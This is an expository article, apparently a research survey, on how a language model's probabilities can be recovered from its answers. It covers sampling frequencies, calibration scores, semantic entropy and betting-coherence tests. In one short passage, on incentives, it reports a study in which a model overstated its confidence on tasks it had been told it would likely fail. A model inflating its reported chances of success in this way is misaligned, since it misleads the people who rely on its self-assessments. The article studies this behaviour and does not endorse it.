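# Recovering a language model's implicit probabilities from answers that were not forecasts

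## Stated and implicit probabilities: the basic ideas

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text, and people now rely on such programs for judgements about uncertain matters, from medical diagnoses to elections. The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for one, and the number it gives is its *stated confidence*. An *implicit probability* is one that an observer computes from answers in which the model never stated it, such as from how often the model gives the same answer or the price at which it will take a bet. The two can disagree, and much of the research concerns when they do and which to trust more.

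Suppose a central bank's interest rate is 4%, and someone wants to know how likely the bank is to cut it by June. They could ask a language model for the probability, or ask it what the rate will be at the end of June and infer the probability from its answer.

### How a model turns probabilities into text

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its network computes a score for every token that could come next and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. These are the *token probabilities*. Software draws one token at random in proportion to them, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

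p(answer | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens makes long answers less probable than short ones, so researchers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean of those probabilities. The probability of a single answer is also split among different wordings, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", so the probability of any one string is lower than the probability of the answer.

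*Temperature* is a setting, T, that controls how strongly sampling favors the more probable tokens. The software in effect raises each token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a model gives "Yes" 0.7 and "No" 0.3, it answers "Yes" 70% of the time at T = 1 and 84% of the time at T = 0.5. As T approaches 0, the answer is always "Yes". The *sampling frequency*, the share of repeated answers to one question that are the same, therefore depends on both the model and the temperature. In practice, answers can vary even at T = 0. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran its GPT-4o agents at that temperature. It put each of 198 hard science questions to the model in three identical, separate calls, and 22.4% of the resulting pairs of answers disagreed.

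Token probabilities describe different things depending on how the model was trained. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which produces a *base model*. *Post-training* then turns it into an assistant, partly by showing it good responses and partly by rewarding responses that people or automatic checks rate highly. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, point out that each reward is for a single response. Based on reward alone, the model does best by putting all its probability on the best response, though developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the base model. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, compared three versions of one small model, Mistral-7B. Sampling frequencies came fairly close to the share of answers that were right in the base version and in a version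 trained further on example responses, but not in a version that had also learned from people's preferences between responses.

Current models usually write out reasoning before they answer. That reasoning mostly determines the final "Yes" or "No", so the token probability of that word may be close to 1 however uncertain the answer was at the start. The uncertainty appears instead as variation between runs of reasoning. This variation is an imperfect measure. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models reason through school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right but was often only a weak plurality of the samples, so its frequency understated its reliability.

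Outsiders also have fewer usable settings than they once did. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, tells them to remove the temperature and token-probability settings from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6 Astra cannot run with reasoning switched off, so anyone outside OpenAI has to work from the text of its answers. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*.

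### Scoring a set of probabilities

*Calibration* is how well probabilities match outcomes. In a well-calibrated set of predictions, about 70% of the things given a 70% probability turn out to be true, and the same holds at every other level. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions because a single outcome can hardly show that 70% was the wrong number. Here are ten made-up predictions, with 1 for events that happened and 0 for those that did not.

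| Prediction | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The *Brier score* is the average of the last column, 2.24 ÷ 10 = 0.224, and lower is better. Suppose an event's true chance is p and the forecaster reports q. The expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when q = p, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true chance. Statisticians call any score with this property a *proper scoring rule*.

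*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures calibration alone. To compute it, the analyst groups the predictions by probability and compares each group's probability with the fraction that came true. Three of the four predictions at 0.9 came true, a gap of 0.15. The gap is 0.067 for the three at 0.6 and 0.133 for the three at 0.2. Weighting each gap by the group's share of the predictions gives 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.067 + 0.3 × 0.133 = 0.12. Real predictions take many values, so the analyst has to sort them into bins. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the result changes with the choice of bins.

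Ranking accuracy, or *AUROC*, depends only on the order of the probabilities. It is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting half. Six events in the table happened and four did not, which makes 24 pairs. The event that happened has the higher probability in 13 pairs and ties in 7, so the AUROC is 16.5 ÷ 24, or about 0.69. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

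A forecaster can do well on one of the three measures and poorly on another. Someone who answered 0.6 to all ten questions would have an ECE of zero, because six of the ten events happened, but an AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.24. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation with 100,000 questions and ten answers to each. One estimator in the simulation used only the difficulty of each question and ignored the answer. It had a respectable ECE of 0.01, Brier score of 0.17 and AUROC of 0.83, although it could not distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

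### Four things a number may be a probability of

Suppose a model puts the chance of a rate cut by June at 35%. This is an *event probability*, the chance that something in the world is or will be the case. If the model has to predict yes or no, it answers "No", and its *answer confidence*, the chance that this answer is correct, is 65%. If it gets the same yes-or-no question in a hundred separate conversations, it may well answer "No" in 95 of them, since "No" is the better guess every time. This 95% is the probability that the model will give a particular answer. If it is asked what share of economists expect a cut, it may reply 20%, which is a claim about a population. The four percentages don't contradict each other because each measures something different.

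Wagner and Abend build their argument on this kind of difference. In their example, someone who predicts the tosses of a biased coin and wants to be right as often as possible should always call the more likely side, so their predictions show which side is more likely but not by how much. Many studies find that post-trained models' token probabilities exceed their accuracy, and describe this as a failure of calibration. Wagner and Abend call this description a category error, because a model that has learned to give its best answer was never supposed to spread its answers in proportion to the odds. Base models have a different weakness, because their probabilities follow what people write. Earlier language models tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow. Wagner and Abend propose asking the model for the probability directly.

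Their objection applies most strongly to post-trained models. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question from many models. When base models answered without written reasoning, the frequency of the most common answer tracked its accuracy on nearly every test. The objection also does not apply to bets or estimates, where the best response changes with the probability.

Population shares need the same care, and it is better to ask a model for them directly than to infer them from how likely it is to give each answer. If a tenth of the public thought the Earth flat, a model that answered in proportion to opinion would tell one user in ten that it is flat. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, had three models answer questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, as a typical member of a given country. They also had each model write out the percentage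 of that country's people who would choose each option. On 37% of the questions, the option with the highest token probability was not the one with the largest percentage. The written percentages were much closer to the real spread of opinion, while the token probabilities were concentrated on one or two options. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports a similar result for an American survey. On a distance measure where 0 means identical, the distributions that models wrote out were 0.011 to 0.023 from the human ones, while tallies of single answers were 0.056 to 0.090 away.

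### Three degrees of indirectness

Methods for obtaining a probability also differ in how directly the user asks for it. In the most direct method, the user asks for the probability itself. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses a typical wording, "With what probability is the answer to the following question 'Yes'?", and instructs the model to reply with a single number between 0 and 1.

At the second degree, the user asks for the probabilities of linked events and computes the probability of interest from them. The same study took forecasting questions from ForecastBench and added their complements (will the event *not* happen?) and versions with a different threshold. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) asks for the chances of various stock-market events to four decimal places, either one at a time or as a list.

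At the third degree, the question calls for an answer, a number or a decision and does not mention probability. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, for instance, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease. Some of their other prompts, such as an instruction to act only if the probability exceeds a given threshold, fall between the degrees.

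Much of the evidence comes from the second degree. One advantage is that a researcher can check whether linked probabilities are coherent, meaning that they follow the rules of probability, without waiting for outcomes. But the model is still producing probabilities on request, and whatever distorts a direct answer may distort the linked ones too. These results are therefore weak evidence about questions that don't ask for probabilities.

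For the rate cut, the main routes look like this. The replies are invented, and the model is a post-trained one.

| Route | Question to the model | Reply | Probability of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | How likely is a cut by June? | 35% | 35% |
| Linked events | How likely is a cut by March? If there is none, how likely is one between March and June? | 10%; 25% | 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 32.5% |
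| Token probability | Will the bank cut by June, yes or no? | "Yes" 0.04, "No" 0.76, other tokens 0.20 | 0.04 ÷ 0.80 = 5% |
| Sampling frequency | The same, in 100 separate conversations | "Yes" 5 times | 5% |
| Estimate | What will the rate be, on average, at the end of June? | 3.92% | 0.08 ÷ 0.25 = 32% |
| Stories | Write a story about a family renewing its mortgage in July (100 times) | The bank has cut in 40 stories | 40% |
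| Bet | Would you buy a ticket that pays $100 if the bank cuts? | Yes at $30, no at $40 | 30% to 40% |

Each calculation rests on an assumption. The estimate of 32% assumes that the bank will either leave the rate alone or cut it once, by a quarter of a point. The bet assumes that only expected money affects the model's choice. The two figures of 5% are good measures of what the model will output but, for the reason Wagner and Abend give, poor measures of how likely the event is. A researcher can also fit one number, a *latent belief*, to many such answers, as Smolin and Wilder do with 16 prompts. Another option is to train a *probe*, a small model that estimates a quantity from the network's internal activations.

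### Why anyone looks past the stated number

In early experiments, the probabilities that models stated were poor. *Forecasting Future World Events* (2022) describes a 2022 test in which Kirk Bonde had OpenAI's GPT-3 assign probabilities to questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Across 770 questions, its Brier score was 0.33, worse than the 0.25 that a constant answer of 50% would have scored. The site's human forecasters scored 0.19. Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to express calibrated confidence in words, but they trained it on simple mathematics and doubted that the skill would carry over to forecasting. In *Straightforwardly eliciting probabilities from GPT-3*, Nuño Sempere (2023) proposed either comparing the token probabilities of "Yes" and "No" or asking for a percentage. Adding a worked example of reasoning from historical frequencies helped somewhat, but Sempere judged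 the results mediocre and stopped trying to improve them.

Models have since improved a great deal, and the worry now is distorted confidence rather than incompetence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe several ways training can make a model's confidence diverge from its accuracy. Most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing. Post-trained models are also more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. Calibration figures would reveal such distortion, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports they reviewed for nine recent model families. Incentives are another concern, because a model that gains from being hired for a task has a reason to overstate its chances of success. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026)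 found that a model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

Another reason to recover implicit probabilities is that most of what models produce contains no stated probability. An AI agent that buys a component or deletes a file has acted on some view of the risks, which its user may want to know. If the user asks for a probability later, the agent may state one that doesn't fit the action. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) gives a test for this mismatch. If the stated probability contains all the information behind the model's choice, then also knowing the choice should not improve predictions of the outcome.

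Asking a model directly for a probability can still be useful. Smolin and Wilder found that stated probabilities were relatively good measures of the latent belief they fitted, especially in the most capable models. Anyone who proposes an indirect method therefore has to show that it improves on asking directly.

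## Frequencies in repeated answers

A researcher measures a *sampling frequency* by asking a model the same question many times and counting the answers. Suppose the researcher asks 20 times which city hosted the 1904 Olympics, and the model answers St Louis 14 times, Chicago 4 times and London twice. The sampling frequencies are 70%, 20% and 10%. The researcher hopes to read the 70% as the model's answer confidence, the chance that St Louis is correct.

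Each answer should come from a new conversation, because answers influence one another when the model can see its earlier ones. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) told five models to give ten answers in one reply, each with a 15% chance of being "1". Ten independent draws would contain exactly one "1" about 35% of the time. Most of the models gave exactly one far more often, apparently to keep the share of "1"s close to 15%.

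The count is also subject to sampling error. If the model's true share for an answer is p, the standard error of the observed share in n answers is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true share of 0.7, this is about 0.10 with 20 answers and 0.05 with 100, so 20 answers could easily show 60% or 80%. The formula misleadingly gives an error of zero when all the answers agree. A model that gives some other answer 14% of the time will still produce 20 identical answers in about 5% of samples of that size. Small samples also exaggerate the share of the most common answer. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the more common one makes up 62% of ten answers on average. Asking more times reduces these errors and so gives a better measurement of what the model tends to say, but not of whether it is right.

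### Grouping by meaning

"St Louis" and "It was held in St. Louis, Missouri" should count as one answer. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) uses a common rule: a small language model estimates the probability that one answer implies another, and two answers are grouped only if this probability is above 0.5 in both directions. Both directions are needed because "St Louis" implies "a city in Missouri" but not the reverse. For most answers to mathematics problems, Nakkiran and colleagues extracted the final result. For other questions, they had a second language model shorten each answer and judge which ones matched.

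Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a medical example of why grouping matters. A model may assign a probability of 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation", then 0.20 and 0.40 after a harmless rewording of the prompt. The favored phrase has changed, but the total for an urgent case is 0.60 both times. Dixon stresses that 0.60 is still only the probability that the model uses those words. A comparison with cases whose true state is known might show that the chance of an urgent case is only 0.51.

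Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used such groups to detect unreliable answers. *Semantic entropy* measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings:

H = −Σ p(group) × ln p(group)

The entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing. For the Olympic example it is 0.80. If the six answers other than St Louis had named six different cities, the entropy would be 1.15, although the share for St Louis would still be 70%. Entropy takes account of the whole spread of answers, but it is not a probability, and researchers mostly use it to rank answers from more to less reliable.

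Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect only confabulations, which are wrong answers that the model produces arbitrarily and that therefore vary between attempts. An error that the model repeats every time has an entropy of zero, just like a correct answer that it repeats every time. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) summarizes a 2025 study in which Tan and colleagues drew 15 answers to each question. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for detecting errors that varied between answers, but only 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, for errors that were the same in every answer.

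### Why frequencies could be calibrated

Counting answers doesn't ensure that an answer's share matches its chance of being right. Nakkiran and colleagues call a model *semantically calibrated* if, across questions where the most common meaning makes up a given share of its answers, that meaning is right for the same share of the questions. They argue that base models should often have this property even though nobody trains them for it.

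Nakkiran and colleagues start from the log loss, which pretraining minimizes. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose that on many questions the model's most likely answer gets 70% of the probability but is right only 60% of the time. The model could be adjusted by multiplying the probability of every wording of that answer by 6/7 and the probability of everything else by 4/3. Its loss would then rise by ln(7/6) = 0.154 on the 60% of questions where the answer is right and fall by ln(4/3) = 0.288 on the other 40%, an average drop of about 0.023. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in their sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

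The next step assumes that pretraining lasts long enough for the model to have already learned any improvement that is easy for it to learn. This assumption has only partial theoretical support.

How easily a model can learn the adjustment depends on the question. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely as its eventual answer, it has to change the probabilities of its first token. This requires an early estimate of how likely it is to answer "Paris", but not of whether "Paris" is correct. A model could plausibly make such an estimate for the capital of France, but not for a long calculation, whose result it cannot predict until it has done the calculation.

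The theory therefore predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly. It does not predict this for models that write out reasoning first, or for models trained on rewards or preferences, since that training does not minimize the log loss. Further training on example responses does minimize it, which fits the comparison of three Mistral versions described earlier.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the predictions in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Google models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade school) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The team used up to 10,000 questions from each set and sampled answers at a temperature of 1. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated whether they answered in single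 words or full sentences, and those with under a billion parameters did about as well as large ones. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because their most common answer was right less often than its share of the answers implied. Written reasoning also upset calibration on the mathematics problems, where post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

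A further experiment tested the proposed mechanism. For five Qwen base models and three styles of answer, the team trained a small add-on to predict the model's distribution of answers from the question alone. The model tended to be well calibrated where the add-on predicted this distribution well, but calibration was poor where it predicted badly, which was mostly in the cases with written reasoning.

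The result concerns only the most common answer, so it does not imply that Chicago, with a 20% share of the answers, has a 20% chance of being right. It also requires questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. All four of their datasets have known answers, so the experiments provide little evidence about the probabilities of future events.

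### The same belief under different answering policies

A model that always gives its best guess, like the person calling the biased coin in Wagner and Abend's example, will say "Yes" every time even if its estimated probability of "Yes" is only 55%. If it answers in proportion to its estimate, it will say "Yes" 55% of the time. The frequency of "Yes" therefore depends on how the model picks its answers as well as on its estimate.

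Over many such questions, a model that always says "Yes" is right 55% of the time, while one that says "Yes" 55% of the time is right 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of the time. Always saying "Yes" therefore gets more answers right, but it makes the answer frequencies worse as probabilities. Reading the frequency of "Yes" as a probability of 100% gives a Brier score of 0.45, whereas a stated 55% would score 0.2475.

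Written reasoning can produce frequencies between these extremes. Suppose a model's estimates across runs of reasoning are normally distributed around 55%, and it says "Yes" whenever its estimate exceeds 50%. It will say "Yes" 69% of the time if the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, and 99% of the time if it is 2 points. The model's belief is the same in both cases, so the difference in frequency comes only from the amount of noise in the reasoning.

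One of Yang and Zhang's tests shows that a model can work out a probability without its choices reflecting it. The models had to assign a piece of genetic material that matched two genes equally well, so that the final totals would reflect the true proportions. Of the pieces already assigned, 1,000 belonged to gene A and 1,500 to gene B. All five models worked out that they should choose A 40% of the time, but in repeated trials they almost never chose it.

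*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) shows how far answer frequencies can be from accuracy on hard questions. Participants in a graduate course drew 50 answers to each question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, for a total of 265,000 answers. These are the results for GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. "Agreement" is the average share of answers that matched the most common one.

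| Model | Agreement | Most common answer correct | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80% | 52% | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with written reasoning | 79% | 58% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 0.41 | 0.42 |

All four Brier scores are worse than the 0.25 that would result from always forecasting 50%. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. A smaller check on three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, found similar overconfidence in the most capable one. Part of the agreement came from the position of the options. Althoubi reports that when Ding changed their order, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%.

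These figures could mean that GPT-4.1 was wrongly certain, or that it was unsure and repeated its best guess. Counting answers cannot distinguish between the two. Higher agreement among answers still went with higher accuracy for every model and both sets of questions that Ding examined, though the correlation never exceeded 0.6.

### Asking for random answers

When a model is unsure but gives the same answer every time, telling it to vary its answers works badly as a remedy. Yang and Zhang instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with a probability of 45% and "0" otherwise. In 100 separate calls, it answered "1" twice. Across the whole range of probabilities, it almost never answered "1" when the requested probability was below one half and almost always did when it was above. Raising the temperature to the maximum of 2 had practically no effect, and seven other models behaved the same way.

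Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, explain why temperature does not help. They asked GPT-4o for draws from a distribution with 70% A and 30% B, and it answered A in all 200 calls. In such tasks, the raw scores (logits) of the two leading tokens differed by 3.75 to more than 16. At temperature T, a gap of g makes the leading token e^(g/T) times as likely as the next, so a gap of 14 would give odds of 70 to 30 only at a temperature of about 17. When they asked the same model to describe the distribution in a single reply, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

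Newer models still have this problem. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested six models, three of them at the frontier, and found that their choices did not follow the probabilities in their instructions. It then gave them a random-number tool. The frontier models used it every time and chose the less likely action 179, 178 and 168 times in 960 decisions, against an expected 166. They had evidently interpreted the instructions correctly and lacked only a source of randomness.

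Following such an instruction is a different task from revealing uncertainty, because the experimenter supplies the probability. A model's failure to follow it therefore does not show that the model's ordinary answers are uninformative. The experiments do show that a model can represent a probability correctly while its choices bear little relation to it. A random-number tool would not make frequencies a better implicit measure, because the model would have to settle on a number before using the tool, and the researcher could ask for that number directly.

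Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast without instructing the model to be random. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, they asked Llama 3.3 70B which of 300 American airports a traveler leaving Indianapolis would go to. In 300 calls that each asked for one destination, the model always picked Chicago O'Hare at a temperature of 0.2. At a temperature of 1, it picked O'Hare 97% of the time and Chicago Midway 3%. When the researchers asked for the probabilities of all the destinations in a single reply, the model spread them over about 35 airports.

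The quantity being estimated is a population share, the proportion of travelers who prefer each destination. If a model estimates that O'Hare is the most popular choice, with perhaps a sixth of travelers, it can reasonably name O'Hare every time. The written distribution is more informative, but Huang and colleagues did not compare it with real travel data. They also found that a larger Llama model gave a substantially different distribution. The two models disagreed on the most likely destination for 14 of the 20 traveler profiles they tried.

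### How training and reasoning reduce variety

Post-training makes a model's repeated answers more alike. Jang and colleagues measured the distance between the requested and actual distributions of answers as half the sum of the absolute differences between each answer's shares. A perfect match scores 0, and answering A every time when asked for 70% A scores 0.3. Averaged over five tasks, the distance was 0.19 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.34 for the post-trained version. For Qwen2.5 7B, it rose from 0.20 to 0.54. In the OLMo 2 family, whose developers publish every intermediate version, it increased at each stage of post-training, from 0.24 to 0.44. More training on ordinary text and code did not have this effect.

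Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed a later model, Olmo 3 7B, through its stages of training. They drew 16 answers to each prompt, using prompts from 15 tasks, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The reasoning version kept 38% of the base model's diversity, and the ordinary assistant kept 34%. Versions trained with rewards alone, without the example responses, kept 93%.

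In the reasoning version of Olmo 3, nearly all the loss of variety occurred during training on examples. This complicates Nakkiran and colleagues' account, in which such training preserves calibration and training with rewards puts it at risk. The examples came from only two other models. Because training with log loss teaches a model to match the variety in its data, uniform examples may produce uniform answers.

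A model's answers can also become less diverse without its calibration getting worse, because a model that is right more often should give more consistent answers. On GSM8K, the share of single attempts that were correct rose from 56% in the base version of Olmo 3 to 93% in the reasoning version. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by looking only at correct answers. In those answers, 83% of the decline in diversity remained on a set of tasks with strict formatting instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems.

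Reasoning itself makes a model's wrong answers more likely to match. Althoubi isolated this effect with two Qwen3 models whose written reasoning can be switched on and off without changing their parameters. Althoubi drew eight answers to each of 1,171 problems and computed the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would be identical. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, turning reasoning on raised this chance from 38% to 51% in the smaller model and from 30% to 49% in the larger one. The chance rose in all ten comparisons of this kind. Models make fewer mistakes with reasoning on, so the two modes failed on different problems, but the result held when Althoubi compared only problems on which both modes had failed at least twice.

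Karouzos and colleagues, by contrast, found that suppressing Olmo 3's written reasoning did not restore the diversity of its answers. The two findings are compatible, since Althoubi counted only wrong answers, while Karouzos and colleagues measured differences in meaning among all answers. On mathematics problems, their models' answers were also less consistent with one another without reasoning.

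Reasoning makes mistakes rarer but harder to detect from answer frequencies. With reasoning on, the share of problems on which the Qwen3 models failed in more than half their attempts fell from 37% to 14%, but in the remaining failures the models were more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. Frequencies are still useful for ranking answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that they tracked correctness across 36 combinations of reasoning models and datasets, though it noted that they are not probabilities of being correct. More samples improve them, but *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that they consistently lagged behind stated confidence.

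### Varying the question and the evidence

If a model keeps giving the same answer to a question, a researcher can change the question slightly. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, asked each question in six wordings and took one answer to each wording. They reason that the answer should depend on the question's meaning, so the model's uncertainty about a question is its average answer distribution over all the ways of expressing that meaning.

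Rewording can also show where the variation comes from. Suppose a model always says "Yes" to three of five wordings and "No" to the other two. The answers to any one wording suggest complete certainty, but the pooled frequency of "Yes" is 60%. Counting "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0, the variance of the pooled answers is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, all of it between wordings. If the model had instead said "Yes" 60% of the time to every wording, the variance would still be 0.24, but all of it would be within wordings. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes prompt changes as providing information about the model's stability that plain repetition misses.

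On 2,000 factual questions, Cox and colleagues found that mixing wordings made it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones. They call this better calibration, but they measured it with AUROC, which does not show whether a pooled frequency of 60% means a 60% chance of being right. A model that is nearly undecided will probably change its answer more readily than one that is sure, but how often it changes also depends on how different the wordings are.

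Jang and colleagues tried a similar fix for simulated opinion polls, in which GPT-4o answered as American survey respondents. Varying the question wording and option order brought the simulated results 21% closer to the real ones. Asking the model directly for the distribution of opinion reduced the distance by more than half, from 0.46 to 0.22.

Researchers can also vary how much evidence the model sees. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, van Buuren (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 400 questions about short passages, ten times each, with the passages cut to various lengths. An uncertain model should give more varied answers as the evidence disappears. In 148 questions that depended heavily on the passage, accuracy fell to 5% when the model saw none of it, but the most common answer still made up 52% of the answers on average. Entropy rose much more clearly than that share fell. However, this comparison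 favors entropy, because van Buuren chose these questions partly for having varied answers without the passage. Across all 400 questions, entropy explained at most about 6 percentage points more of the variation in accuracy than the most common answer's share did.

The test is most revealing when the answers without evidence all agree. Asked what AFC stands for, the model said the Asian Football Confederation every time, with trivial differences in wording. Given the passage, which was about the Super Bowl, it always said the American Football Conference. The question was ambiguous, but the original frequencies didn't show this. In 41 of the 400 questions, the model was consistently wrong without a passage and right with one.

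Researchers who have questions with known answers can instead recalibrate the frequencies. In Ding's data, the answers that GPT-4.1 gave at least 80% of the time were right in 52% of cases, so 52% is a better estimate for new answers of that kind than the raw frequency. But recalibration cannot recover differences in confidence that the frequencies do not show. If a model is 55% sure of its answer to one question and 95% sure of its answer to another, but repeats each answer every time, both answers will receive the same corrected probability.

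Restoring those distinctions requires changing the model. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a training method in which the reward for each sampled answer depends on whether it is correct and how well it agrees with the model's other answers. This changes how often the model gives each answer, so that the frequencies become better guides to accuracy. Most other calibration methods train a model to state its confidence and leave its answers largely unchanged.

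## Consistency across related questions

A researcher can check whether a model's answers fit together by asking about several linked events, which repeating one question doesn't test. If a model gives a rate cut by June a 35% chance, it should give "no cut by June" 65%, because the two must add up to 100%. Probabilities that follow every such rule are *coherent*, even if they are inaccurate.

If a model's answers are coherent, a researcher can combine some of them to calculate a probability the model was never asked for. Otherwise, no single set of beliefs fits all the answers, and the calculated probability depends on which questions the researcher picked.

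A few probability rules are enough to follow most of the tests. Under the *negation* rule, P(A) and P(not A) sum to 1. Under the *conjunction* rule, P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1. The *conditional* rule is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The fourth rule, *expected evidence*, is that the model's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities it would give after learning each possible outcome of another event, weighted by the probability it gives each outcome. Suppose it gives a recession a 20% chance, and gives a rate cut a 75% chance if there is a recession and 25% if there is not. Its current probability of a cut must then be 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 35%.

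### The sure-loss argument

Frank Ramsey (1926) and Bruno de Finetti (1937) defended these rules with an argument about betting. Suppose that anyone who gives an event a 35% chance will buy or sell, for $35, a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. Someone whose probabilities break the rules will then accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, in separate chats, gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not. If the model bet at these probabilities, it would pay $35 for a ticket worth $100 if China did so and $88 for a ticket worth $100 if China did not. Exactly one ticket would pay out, so the model would lose $23 either way. If the percentages had added up to less than 100, someone could have made a sure profit by buying both tickets from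 the model at its prices.

A set of bets like this is called a *Dutch book*. Nobody can construct one against probabilities that follow the rules. The Dutch book argument assumes that the model would trade at the stated prices, but answering questions is not an offer to trade. Even without any betting, 35% and 88% cannot both be right. The sure loss doesn't show which is wrong, and the best estimate of the probability of a blockade could be 12%, 35% or some other number.

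### Working out a probability from linked answers

Let A be a rate cut by June and B a rise in house prices this year. Suppose a model puts P(A and B) at 0.18 in one conversation and P(B given A) at 0.60 in another. The definition of conditional probability then gives P(A) = 0.18 ÷ 0.60 = 0.30, although neither question was about the probability of a cut on its own.

Dividing by P(B given A) magnifies errors. Changing the model's answer from 0.18 to 0.21 would have raised the result from 0.30 to 0.35. If P(B given A) had been only 0.10, the same change would have raised the result by 0.30. The method therefore works best when B is likely given A.

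Suppose the researcher also asks for P(A) directly and gets 0.45. The three answers are incoherent, because 0.45 × 0.60 is 0.27, not 0.18. The researcher can look for the nearest coherent set instead of choosing between 0.30 and 0.45. This set is the three numbers that satisfy the rule and differ least from the model's answers. Which set is nearest depends on how distance is measured. The table shows the nearest set under two measures, the sum of squared changes and a measure based on betting profits, explained below.

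| | Model's answer | Nearest by betting profit | Nearest by squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| P(B given A) | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| P(A and B) | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

P(A) ends up much closer to 0.45 than to 0.30 because the other two numbers also change. Both measures treat the three answers as equally reliable. A researcher who distrusts the direct answer can give it less weight. If it gets no weight, P(A) is 0.30 again.

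### Measuring incoherence

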